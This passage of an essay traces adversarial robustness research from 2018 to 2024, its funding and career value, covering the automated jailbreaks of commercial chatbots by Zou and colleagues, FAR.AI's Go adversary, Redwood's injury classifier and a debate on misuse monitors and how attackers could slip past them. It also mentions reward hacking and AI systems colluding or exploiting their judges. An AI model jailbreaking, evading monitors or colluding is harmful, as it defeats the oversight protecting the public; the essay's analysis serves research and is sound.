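|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 75 (Critch) | Normal | 3 | 75 | 75 |
| Reliability reaches 75 (Critch) | Extra | 1.5 | 75 | 67.5 |
| Sum reaches 150 (Christiano) | Normal | 3 | 75 | 75 |
| Sum reaches 150 (Christiano) | Extra | 2 | 80 | 70 |

Under Critch's rule, the extra research brings release forward by eighteen months without changing reliability. Under Christiano's rule, it brings release forward by a year and makes the system 5 points more reliable.

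Critch replied that he was more or less assuming a fixed threshold. He thought reliability dominated real deployment decisions so much that treating it as the only factor was roughly correct. Slower progress on robustness, he reasoned, would therefore delay the release of transformative technology much more than it would change how safe the technology was when released. He added that he did not want people to be afraid of robustness research and still recommended learning about it.

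Both rules are cases of a more general one, in which the company weights reliability by w and speed by 1 − w, and releases the system when the weighted average reaches 75. With the extra research, the company releases the system after 3/(1 + w) years, when its reliability is 60 + 30/(1 + w). Equal weights give Christiano's rule, and w = 1 gives Critch's. If w is 0.9, which seems a fair reading of Critch's reply, the company releases the system about 17 months early, and reliability is only 0.8 points higher. So they disagree largely about the size of w, and neither offered data on how companies decide.

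Critch's own account of how technical research helps suggests another reply. He argued that it is most useful for showing that companies can meet the demands society will make of them. A company can dismiss a demand as impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years away, but this is harder once researchers have published a solution. The same should apply to a demand for reliability. If regulators raised the threshold from 75 to 80 because better robustness methods were available, the company in the example would release its system after two years with a reliability of 80, as it would under Christiano's rule.

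Another commenter argued that most such demands require a system to have some property, such as never deceiving people into thinking it is human, and that developers need robustness research to make sure the property holds in every situation. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) likewise expected that regulators could set higher standards if researchers had solutions ready.

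Christiano's other objection was to the gap between helpfulness and educational value. Critch thought robustness was worth studying because people will hand tasks to AI systems an enormous number of times. To be even 55% sure that a million such operations will all avoid catastrophe, we need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one. Even if the first thousand operations were safe in a controlled setting, researchers still have to ask whether the next million will be safe as conditions change. Christiano pointed out that robustness research basically aims to answer this question. If the question matters so much, it seems odd to give the field 1/10 for helpfulness unless its researchers are making no progress on it.

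### What customers may not pay for

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda by Dan Hendrycks, Carlini and two other machine learning researchers, treats robustness as one of four areas that need work. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that companies have incentives to make systems partly robust, but doubted that these incentives extend to rare events outside anyone's experience.

Hendrycks and colleagues use stop signs as an example. A company could not sell self-driving cars that missed ordinary stop signs. But the cars will also encounter real signs that are half hidden, as well as signs they should ignore, such as those printed on shirts or held upside down by traffic officers. The researchers wrote that even petabytes of driving data had not made models robust to unusual road scenes. This partly supports Critch, because companies were clearly spending money on the problem.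 But his neglect score compares progress with need, and a large gap remained despite the spending.

Competition can also push companies to release products too early. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 737 MAX, which Boeing built with unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. A reliability threshold only protects people if somebody can check whether a product has reached it. Boeing's customers certainly cared about reliability, but they could not see that the aircraft lacked it.

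The incentive claim is weaker still for deliberate misuse. Critch scored robustness to changing conditions, and a customer whose system fails in the rain will complain. When someone uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning, the customer is the attacker, and the victim may never have used the product. A company might still pay to prevent this for fear of lawsuits, regulation or bad publicity, but Critch's argument about sales doesn't show that it would. By 2025 and 2026, it was easier to judge whether companies did pay.

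On attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the complaint that Gilmer and colleagues had made in 2018, that researchers concentrated too heavily on small changes to an input. They wanted more work on attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender has not anticipated. They also suggested some defences that depend on realistic conditions:

- A self-driving car has several cameras, so it could check whether an altered image is consistent with what the others record.
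- If outsiders can only send queries to a private model, its owner may be able to stop attackers who have few queries or none.
- A defence could keep adapting while the system is in use, since most existing defences stay fixed.

### Three dots, one dot, two dots

In 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside covered much of the same ground for readers who were worried about existential risk, in the fifth post of their *Pragmatic AI Safety* sequence. They rated each area with one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Six of their areas are enough for a comparison:

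| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | ••• | • | •• |
| Anomaly detection (noticing unusual inputs or events) | ••• | •• | •• |
| Interpretable uncertainty (models that convey how sure they are) | •• | • | •• |
| Transparency (understanding how models work inside) | ••• | • | • |
| Power-averseness (models that avoid gaining needless power) | ••• | ••• | •• |
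| Automated moral philosophy (systems that do original work in ethics) | ••• | ••• | • |

Neglectedness here means roughly the same as in the 1/N rule. Adversarial robustness got one dot because numerous researchers worked on it, and power-averseness got three because only a handful did. Hendrycks and Woodside noted that the most cited paper on anomaly detection had somewhat more than 1,000 citations, while one on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000. Citations only crudely measure how many people work in a field, but a tenfold gap is hard to dismiss. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reached a similar conclusion in 2023.

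Hendrycks and Woodside gave adversarial robustness three dots for importance because they thought safe superintelligence would require very high reliability. They were thinking more of AI systems that exploit one another than of human attackers. Developers might train one system to earn high scores from another that has learned what people value. If the scoring system has flaws, the system in training has an incentive to find them, as an attacker looks for adversarial examples. In a boat-racing game that Hendrycks and colleagues had described in 2021, an agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.

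Hendrycks and Woodside's three dots for importance seem to conflict with Critch's 1/10 for helpfulness, partly because they rated different kinds of robustness. Critch also gave areas lower scores for speeding up deployment, whereas Hendrycks and Woodside assessed separately whether safety research makes AI systems more capable in general. They found that almost no robustness method for images had this effect, and that adversarial training greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures.

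They list this drawback as a criticism of the field, since a safety measure that makes products worse is harder to adopt. It also weakens both of Critch's claims as applied to adversarial training. A company has little commercial reason to fund a method that makes its product worse for most customers, and such a method is unlikely to get the product to market sooner.

The transparency row shows that a field's rating depends on how neglect is defined. Hendrycks and Woodside gave transparency one dot for neglectedness, whereas Critch had given interpretability, nearly the same field, 6/10 for neglect. The two ratings are compatible, because Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that the field had ample funding and a large community but had not met its own goals. A field with many researchers and little progress is crowded by headcount but neglected in Critch's sense. Adversarial robustness in 2022 fits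 that description fairly well. Hendrycks and Woodside described progress as slow, and no model had reached human-level robustness even on MNIST's handwritten digits.

### Images before text

Hendrycks and Woodside defended the field's habit of studying images. Gradient attacks suit images because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, whereas words cannot. Attacks on text models were therefore weaker in 2022, and often did not use gradients. Hendrycks and Woodside expected attacks to grow stronger as AI systems became more intelligent, so they wanted researchers to practise against the strongest attacks available.

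Hendrycks and Woodside wanted safety research to avoid making models more capable in general. They also noted that adversarial examples written by hand seemed to have this effect on text models, while automated attacks on text had little of it.

This case for images depends on lessons from images carrying over to other systems. Hendrycks and Woodside list several criticisms, without necessarily agreeing with them, including that little knowledge seemed to be passing between work on images and work on text. It was also unclear how much image-like signals would matter to powerful AI systems outside perception. Someone who began a doctorate on image defences in 2022 was joining the busiest part of the field, and much of the work's value depended on its lessons carrying over.

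Their list also includes the familiar complaint that researchers focus on particular changes to images, and a more speculative one, that two sufficiently intelligent systems would always collude. A robust scoring system would then be useless, because it would side with the system it was supposed to judge. If that is right, it removes much of the reason for three dots, but it doesn't affect defences against human attackers.

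### From a crowded field to a low marginal value

The dots rank areas but don't show how far apart they are, so multiplying them, as the usual framework multiplies importance, neglectedness and tractability, is unreliable. Taken as numbers, the dots give adversarial robustness a score of 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 and automated moral philosophy 3 × 3 × 1 = 9. But a two-dot area could be ten times as tractable as a one-dot area. This is plausible here, since Hendrycks and Woodside thought robustness had problems ready to work on, while nobody was working on automated moral philosophy at all. Robustness would then score 3 × 1 × 10 = 30, and moral philosophy would still score 9. If each extra dot for neglectedness stands for a factor of ten instead, moral philosophy scores 3 × 100 × 1 = 300 and robustness is back to 6.

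Some comparisons are more reliable because they don't depend on how much a dot is worth. Anomaly detection, for example, ranks above adversarial robustness because it has at least as many dots in every column and one more for neglectedness. Even this assumes that all areas with three dots for importance are equally important. Three was the highest rating available, and Hendrycks and Woodside gave it to most of the areas they rated, so those areas may differ greatly in importance.

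A rating for a whole field can also be badly wrong about its parts. Hendrycks and Woodside gave adversarial robustness one dot for neglectedness, but said in the same entry that aspects of it were neglected. Few people studied robustness in large models, and few prepared for attacks of a kind the defender hasn't foreseen or for attackers with large budgets, who can change inputs far more than most papers allow.

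Suppose, for illustration, that 950 people work on small changes to images and 50 on unforeseen attacks. Suppose the two problems are equally important and tractable, so that the benefit from each is 100 ln N, where N is the number of people working on it. One more person adds about 0.1 units to the image work and about 2 units to the work on unforeseen attacks. An assessor who treats the whole field as one problem, with 1,000 people and a benefit of 200 ln N, would estimate that any newcomer adds 0.2 units. That is nearly twice the true figure for image work and a tenth of the true figure for unforeseen attacks.

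Having few researchers does not by itself make a part of the field a good choice for newcomers, because some parts are neglected for good reasons. According to Hendrycks and Woodside, academics rarely studied large models because they lacked the computing power. A new doctoral student without computing power would face the same obstacle. A researcher who could get it through a company or a well-funded institute would be in a much better position.

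Few people worked on unforeseen attacks, and computing power does not explain why. Researchers who want to publish have good reason to prefer a standard test with a clear score, and such a test is hard to write for attacks that nobody has specified. If that is the main reason, the neglect reflects academic incentives more than the value of the work, and a newcomer who can tolerate slower recognition might do a lot of good.

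The make-up of the field also affects replaceability. In the invented field of 1,000, a university group that hires from the whole field will get about 19 in 20 of its candidates from the image side. An applicant who wants to work on unforeseen attacks would then be hard to replace, provided the job lets her choose her own topic.

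## 2020 to 2023: funders and safety organisations that entered the field anyway

While Critch and others argued that robustness research was crowded, Open Philanthropy (later renamed Coefficient Giving) recommended about $6 million in university grants for the subject, mostly for adversarial robustness. Two safety organisations, Redwood Research and FAR.AI, also put their own staff on robustness problems. How much difference this made depends on what universities and companies would have done otherwise.

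### The university grants

Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, listed "a number of grants" for adversarial robustness among the year's highlights in AI. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, dates Robin Jia's award to August 2021 in *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant* gives the same month for Shibani Santurkar's. Cihang Xie received a first award in January 2021 and a second in January 2023. Aditi Raghunathan also had support from August 2021, before the grant in the table.

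| Researcher | University | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan (later grant) | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
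| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie (first grant) | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie (second grant) | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | Good Ventures |

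The thirteen grants total $5,988,819, and nearly a quarter of that went to Mądry. Eleven of them were for three years. Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy recommended over $200 million in grants across all its causes in 2020, so the robustness grants together equal about 3% of one year's giving.

Open Philanthropy published almost no reasoning for these awards. *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research*, a typical example, names Xie, the sum and the term, and describes the research "as a means to improve AI safety", but does not discuss how many people already worked on the problem or who else might have paid. Open Philanthropy gave a fuller reason for a much smaller payment of $2,351, which covered technology costs for Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt and two colleagues. They were studying attacks that the defender has not foreseen, and Open Philanthropy believed the work would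 speed up progress on worst-case robustness. Applicants had much more guidance by the 2025 call for proposals, in which Open Philanthropy (2025) starred its favourite topics.

Catherine Olsson, who knew the field and had written the 2018 guide for engineers, investigated at least eight of the thirteen grants for the funder.

### Crowding out

At its simplest, a grant pays for more work. Assuming a graduate student costs $80,000 a year, $6 million pays for 25 students for three years. They would enlarge a field of 1,000 people by 2.5%, and under the 1/N rule each would add no more value than any other newcomer to a crowded field.

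The true increase may be smaller because of crowding out, which happens when a grant pays for work that somebody else would have funded. For example, suppose a laboratory plans three robustness projects at $100,000 each. A government agency would pay for two of them, and the third would not happen. If a philanthropist pays for all three, the agency spends its $200,000 on something else, and the philanthropist has spent $300,000 to add one robustness project.

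The agency's money still does some good. If the philanthropist thinks each project the agency now funds is worth a quarter of a robustness project, the total gain is 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 projects, half of the three the grant appears to buy. This is the replaceability argument with a funder in place of a job applicant, where the agency is the runner-up and what it funds instead is the displacement effect. The role formula gives the same total. With V and V′ both at 1, D at 0.25, q at two-thirds and A at zero, the gain is 0.5 per project, or 1.5 for the three.

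A laboratory might also take both sums and hire more students. In that case there is no crowding out, at least until the professor runs out of good applicants or time to supervise them.

Other funders were paying for similar work by some of the same people. MIT held a separate award for adversarially robust machine learning from August 2018 to July 2021, according to CPS-VO's *SaTC*. MIT reported that Mądry was leading a model robustness project, begun in January 2021, for Singapore's defence technology agency. According to Facebook Research's *Dimitris Tsipras*, Tsipras was Mądry's doctoral student and already working on adversarial robustness when he held a company fellowship in 2020.

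This makes some crowding out likely for the best-known recipients. The extent is hard to estimate because one of those awards was about to end, and the laboratory may have needed to replace it. Crowding out was probably less likely for junior researchers, who have fewer funders to turn to and whose plans are less settled. Open Philanthropy described at least five of the grants as support for early-career research. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* states that the $114,000 was for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students in Xie's laboratory. Without the grant, even those two might have found other funding or worked on something else with Xie.

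### Changing the topic or the researcher

A grant can be valuable without adding any work if it changes what the work is about. Suppose the imaginary laboratory would have studied invisible changes to images, which the philanthropist values at 0.2 per project, but uses the grant to do the same number of projects on realistic attackers, which the philanthropist values at 1 each. The gain is 0.8 per project.

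There is little public sign that Open Philanthropy asked for such a change. Most of its grant descriptions refer to adversarial robustness in general, without specifying a threat model. One exception is a $45,000 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for Stephen Casper's project on latent adversarial training for large language models. This method perturbs a model's internal activity, rather than its input, during training. It was very different from the image defences that Gilmer and colleagues had criticised.

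Brendel's group at Tübingen did produce a paper that addressed a basic weakness in the field, the unreliable testing of defences. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a way to modify a defended network so that any correct attack must break it. If the designers' own attack cannot break the modified network, their original test was too weak to show that the defence works. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this check, while stronger attacks that break those defences passed. It would be a mistake to credit the paper to the grant, though, because Brendel had led a team since 2018, and Carlini and others had been asking for better tests since 2019.

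The third possible effect is that the researchers themselves come to care more about catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy explicitly pursued this elsewhere. It intended its fellowship for doctoral students in AI partly to build a community, and planned gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could meet other researchers with similar interests. In its separate call for alignment proposals, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote that researchers who understood their views on the risks would pursue the research more fruitfully. Beckstead was also an investigator for the grants to Brendel and Xie.

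Open Philanthropy may have hoped that the robustness grants would work in the same way, but it didn't give that as a reason. If they did work that way, the effect could matter more than the papers, since a professor who starts choosing problems with catastrophic misuse in mind may influence a dozen students. Crowding out would also reduce this effect the least, because a government agency probably wouldn't have tried to produce it. But there is little public evidence on whether the grants worked this way. Karnofsky's review of 2020 also reported that Open Philanthropy had temporarily given impact evaluation a lower priority.

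### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research did its own research, so it did not have to persuade professors to share its priorities. Daniel Ziegler, the engineer in the 2018 guide's case study, was by then at Redwood. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) investigated whether adversarial training could make a language system extremely reliable. They hoped to build one that, as far as they could tell, never continued a story with somebody getting hurt. They used injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe that is hard to define precisely and must not happen even once.

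The system used a generator model to suggest ways to continue a story and a classifier model to estimate the probability that each suggestion described an injury. It rejected any suggestion that scored above a threshold. The team could set this threshold low enough to reject even slightly doubtful suggestions without making the remaining text much worse.

Contractors then tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would let through. They used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's estimate and suggested replacements. The team added the successful attacks to the training data and retrained the classifier. This is the same basic loop as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, but with a far broader threat model, since the contractors could write anything.

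Ziegler and colleagues found that, on ordinary stories, filtering reduced the share of injurious continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003%, which would still mean about 30 failures in a million uses. The low threshold achieved this before any adversarial training. Adversarial training did not reduce the rate further, but it increased the time contractors with the tool needed to find a failure from 13 minutes to about 26.

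Four months after the first version of the paper, Ziegler published a much less favourable assessment in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). He wrote that the project had fallen "well short" of its target. A colleague using the team's tools had taken about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass. Ziegler also regretted that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive, and the team added a note to the announcement.

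He had several explanations for the result:

- The team had told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. One was a remark that only implied a throat had been cut the day before. The classifier therefore had little practice with blatant injuries.
- The team retrained the classifier only once while it was collecting attacks with the final version of the tool, so contractors could keep repeating the same simple tricks.
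- The models were small and did not learn much from roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. In a later check with the threshold at 50%, the classifier passed over 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks.
- The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, which would make it look more robust than it was.

Ziegler thought the task was also a poor choice. A classifier could fail because it did not understand that a passage described an injury, and a bigger model would make fewer such mistakes without teaching anyone much about alignment. The catastrophes that worried Redwood, such as a system breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false information, would take skill to cause, and a system can avoid them by not attempting them. The team moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check. Ziegler did not count the project as proof that adversarial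 training fails, because better choices might have produced a better result.

The wider field had already done part of this work, since researchers at Meta and elsewhere had been asking people to write text that fools language models. Redwood had the more unusual aim of almost no failures against attackers who could write whatever they liked. Academic groups have little incentive to take on a goal they will probably miss. In the role formula, V′ was low because the typical robustness researcher would have worked on something else. But V turned out to be fairly low too. According to Ziegler, the project was a useful learning experience but produced much less progress on alignment than the team had hoped.

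His reassessment was unusual by the field's earlier standards. Outsiders had exposed most of the failed defences of 2018, but Redwood kept attacking its own system after publication and reported that the attacks worked.

### A weak opponent for a superhuman Go program

Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022, trained an adversary, a program trained solely to beat KataGo, an AI system that plays the board game Go better than any human. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the organisation's research agenda, reports that the adversary used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo and won 97% of its games against a superhuman version.

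The first attack won 99% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead, but KataGo could defeat it by examining 32 positions before each move. A later attack lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captured the ring. It still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, although about 2,000 are enough to make KataGo strongly superhuman.

FAR.AI chose Go because it expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. They are designed to beat whoever they play, whereas image classifiers are designed mostly to label ordinary pictures correctly. If a superhuman Go program can still lose to an adversary trained with far less compute, it is risky to assume that AI systems will become robust simply by becoming more capable. FAR.AI thought many people in AI safety had assumed this.

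Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the adversary won about 3% of games against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, a low rate but higher than human professionals manage. A Go player on the FAR.AI team adapted the strategy over a few games and then beat Leela Zero frequently. FAR.AI acknowledged that results from Go may not hold elsewhere.

Without FAR.AI, other researchers would probably have discovered the general problem at about the same time. Researchers at DeepMind independently exploited an internal copy of AlphaZero, another superhuman program. FAR.AI may therefore have brought that basic finding forward by a matter of months. It made a larger difference by showing that the attack worked on programs that anyone could download, that it still worked when they searched deeply, and that a person could learn it. The incentive that Critch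 relied on had not led anyone to fix the flaw, perhaps because ordinary opponents hardly ever found it.

### FAR.AI's advice to be selective

In its March 2023 agenda, FAR.AI described adversarial robustness as having "low neglectedness" and low to medium tractability. This assessment was much more cautious than a call to recruit as many robustness researchers as possible, which the Go result might seem to support.

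The tractability judgement rested partly on a decade of slow progress with images. One of the best methods with a mathematical guarantee correctly classified 54.6% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, when an attacker could make changes too small for people to notice. AlexNet, an early neural network, had reached 62% on unaltered photographs in 2012. FAR.AI also faulted existing defences for lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs, a loss it called a "robustness tax".

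FAR.AI's main concern, ahead of human attackers, was that an AI system could learn to exploit flaws in the model that judges it during training, a danger Hendrycks and Woodside had raised. FAR.AI rated this risk as high for most methods that train a system against a learned judge, and lower for methods that have it imitate human demonstrations.

FAR.AI therefore preferred methods that still work when some of the models involved are vulnerable, which it called fault-tolerant alignment. In computer security, an engineer can try to remove every bug from a program or can limit the damage by restricting what the program has access to. Developers could similarly keep the main system from sending queries to the models that check it, or use several different kinds of check so that one attack is less likely to defeat them all. They could also periodically reset the main system to an earlier version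 and retrain it with the current checking model, which then only has to avoid being exploited repeatedly in the same way. FAR.AI considered this approach highly neglected and plausibly tractable, though it needed further work.

The agenda gives subjective probabilities for when somebody will solve adversarial robustness. These are relative to transformative AI, roughly meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the whole economy:

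| When adversarial robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

"Solved" here means that attackers can't exploit a system in ways that cause a catastrophe, though they may still be able to trick it into a bad trade. FAR.AI put an 80% probability on the first transformative systems arriving before the problem was solved even by this fairly modest standard. Fault tolerance would be most useful in those cases.

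The 45% matters most for counterfactual impact. FAR.AI expected that once much of the world economy depends on vulnerable AI systems, spending on robustness could match all of today's spending on information security, or even a country's defence budget. AI systems might also make the research cheaper by doing some of it. The total effort would be orders of magnitude greater than the field receives now.

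Suppose, with invented numbers, that robustness has 1,000 researchers today and the equivalent of 100,000 in a boom after transformative AI arrives, and that the problem is solved after a fixed total amount of work. One extra worker-year today brings the solution forward by a thousandth of a year (about nine hours) if it arrives before the boom, but by a hundred-thousandth of a year (about five minutes) if it arrives during the boom. On these assumptions, a person who joins now to help solve robustness in general has very little effect in the case that FAR.AI considered most likely.

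The calculation leaves out some of the best reasons to start early. A large research effort that begins after transformative AI arrives cannot protect the vulnerable models that developers used to train that AI. Early research may also steer later funding towards better problems. But both reasons favour work that is useful before the research boom, or that changes what others do, over yet another general defence for image classifiers.

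In its career advice, FAR.AI likewise hoped that work on better defences would continue, but called the area relatively crowded and suggested that people "be selective" about their projects. It thought researchers had neglected attackers who are not limited to small changes to an input, training that aims only to rule out catastrophic mistakes, and robustness in systems that resemble future AI, such as large language models. It added in a footnote that people concerned with existential risk had paid robustness comparatively little attention, so the wider field might have left important gaps.

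## 2023 and 2024: jailbroken language models reopen the question

In July 2023, four months after FAR.AI advised people to be selective about robustness projects, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety (a non-profit in San Francisco) and Google DeepMind published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023). They used a program to generate strings of text that jailbroke commercial chatbots, making them comply with requests they would normally refuse. Users had already written many jailbreaks by hand, but earlier automated attacks on these models had mostly failed. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside had given the weakness of attacks on text as one reason to study images.

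### What the automated attack achieved

The researchers tried 388 harmful requests on five commercial models and counted a success whenever a model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

| Model | Developer | Request alone | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 0% | 2.1% |
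| PaLM 2 | Google | 0% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as successful if any of several attack strings worked. For PaLM 2, the team also checked eight answers each time, which makes its rate look higher than the others.

The team had developed the attack on smaller models that anyone can download, without access to the commercial models' weights. According to The New York Times' *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023), the researchers were surprised that the attack worked on closed systems at all.

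Zou and colleagues were wary of reading the 2.1% for Claude 2 as a sign that newer models were becoming robust on their own. One family of open models they used was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so the attack probably transferred unusually well to OpenAI's models. The attack also succeeded on Claude 2 in at least one case with a person's help. Song (2023) reported in *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings* that GPT-4 could be easier to jailbreak than GPT-3.5 in her group's tests, possibly because it follows instructions better.

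The result partly answered the complaint by Gilmer and colleagues that robustness research had no realistic attacker. Someone who wants forbidden instructions from a chatbot can type anything, and has no reason to keep changes to the prompt small. Zou and colleagues thought this made the threat model much clearer than in earlier work on text. But Matt Fredrikson, one of the team, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* that the direct harm from objectionable chatbot text might not be especially severe yet, and that he was more concerned about autonomous systems.

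Zou and colleagues also addressed replaceability unusually directly. They justified publishing by writing that their techniques were straightforward and that any dedicated team would eventually have discovered them. If so, their counterfactual impact was mainly to bring the discovery forward and to warn OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. But they may have understated their impact. Carlini, a co-author, had been on another team that tried and failed to produce reliable automated attacks on text earlier that year, so the method was probably less obvious beforehand than it seemed afterwards.

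Zico Kolter, another co-author, had received one of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants. The paper lists American military research agencies and the National Science Foundation as its funders, so the result is hard to attribute to the grant.

### O'Gara's case for more robustness research

*Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (O'Gara, 2023) based its case for robustness on the threat from human attackers. It was posted on 11 December on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. Most safety researchers who valued robustness had previously worried about one AI system exploiting another.

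Aidan O'Gara argued that AI systems could help people cause a catastrophe, and he found biological weapons the most compelling example. A model with that ability should refuse to help, but attacks succeeded against all the leading models of 2023. He thought the problem was unlikely to go away soon, because after thousands of papers on robustness, the best image classifiers still got three in ten CIFAR-10 pictures wrong under a limited attack. He still thought progress was possible if researchers adopted more realistic threat models. Language models had received much less attention than image classifiers, and a company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious users and adapt its defences.

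He wrote that the chatbots of 2023 lacked key information about biological weapons and might be no more help with them than a search engine. But Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, had told Congress that he saw a substantial risk that this would change within two or three years.

O'Gara concluded that more people should work on robustness, but in the discussion under the post he said he had avoided claiming that it was the best option for any particular person. He wanted robustness to count as useful safety research. An organisation with a dozen researchers might be right to leave it out, but he expected the field to have 10,000 people later in the decade, and a field that size needs more research directions. As the field stood in 2023, he didn't think robustness should make up more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work.

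For a group of twelve, that ceiling is about one person. O'Gara did not say what the share should be once the field had grown, but the same ceiling would allow 500 to 1,000 people in a field of 10,000. This is a claim about how to divide up a field, and it leaves at least nine in ten safety researchers doing something else. Who should be in the other tenth depends on comparative advantage, which the post does not discuss.

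His point about growth is also relevant to the displacement effect. O'Gara worried that the two or three most popular safety topics could not absorb a large influx of people. This resembles Koehler's objection that the runner-up for the hundredth opening has nowhere comparable to go. A researcher who turns a vague worry about jailbreaks into a well-defined problem gives later arrivals something useful to do, which could contribute much more than her own papers.

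### Monitoring instead of robust models

One reply to O'Gara came from Redwood Research, whose own injury classifier had fallen short. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which began as a comment on his post, proposes that companies could prevent catastrophic misuse even with models no more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2.

In the proposal, the company removes sensitive biology from its main model's training data and sells access to a separate biology model. Customers have to prove who they are, for example with a passport. Several AI monitors check their questions and the model's answers, and human experts review the most suspicious exchanges. The company bans anyone it catches planning an attack and reports them to the police.

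The monitors can be weak and still catch an attacker who needs many queries. Redwood Research supposes that an attacker needs 100 queries and that the monitors have a 5% chance of catching each one, while wrongly flagging one innocent query in a thousand. The chance of missing all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the company catches the attacker about 99.4% of the time.

The number of queries matters a great deal here. The last column of this table shows what would happen if better robustness research raised the catch rate to 20%.

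| Queries the attacker needs | Chance of capture at 5% per query | Chance of capture at 20% per query |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 30 | 79% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | Almost 100% |

More robust monitors barely raise the chance of catching an attacker who needs 100 queries, but they more than double it for one who needs ten. Redwood Research thought that a catastrophe would probably take hundreds of queries, because amateurs would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, but acknowledged that a few very good answers might be enough and that its conclusion could depend on this. For cybercrime, the essay's author expected the main danger to be cheaper labour for hackers. Preventing serious damage might then only require keeping the total number of harmful queries below about 100,000, so monitors could miss many of them.

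The calculation also treats every query as a separate chance to catch the attacker. But an attacker who finds a way past all the monitors can use it a hundred times. If one attacker in ten has such a method, the company cannot catch more than 90% of attackers, however many queries they make. Redwood Research hoped that the threat of a ban would stop attackers from experimenting enough to find such a method. The threat may not be enough, because the automated attack of 2023 was developed on open models and then worked on commercial ones.

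O'Gara replied that the proposal still relied on automated monitors, so more robust monitors would make it cheaper or more effective. He estimated the cost of having people review every query instead. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends ten queries a day sends 300 a month. If a reviewer paid $5 an hour spends 15 seconds on each, the review costs $6.25 per subscriber, nearly a third of the subscription. A filter that could reliably dismiss 99% of queries as safe would cut this to about six cents, but if an attacker can fool the filter, the harmful queries will be among the 99% that nobody reads.

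The two sides partly agreed. O'Gara agreed that models of the time could probably meet the 5% standard, though he expected that new attacks and models that accept images would make monitoring harder. Redwood Research agreed that better robustness would still help considerably. Nobody had publicly built or tested such a system in 2023, so both sides were arguing from hypothetical numbers. Companies deployed some of these measures in 2025 and 2026.

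Redwood Research's proposal would change the work of robustness researchers more than it would remove the need for them. Someone has to build monitors that are hard to fool, and Redwood wanted independent teams of biologists and language model experts to try to get past them. But much of the remaining work calls for knowledge of identity checks, fraud or criminal investigation, and a doctorate on adversarial examples does little to provide it.

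O'Gara also thought that, for most people, researching misuse was less effective than researching how to prevent AI systems from taking over. In the role formula, this is a claim about A, the value of the applicant's best alternative. A reader could accept all of O'Gara's claims about misuse and still choose another field for this reason.

### What a company has reason to pay for

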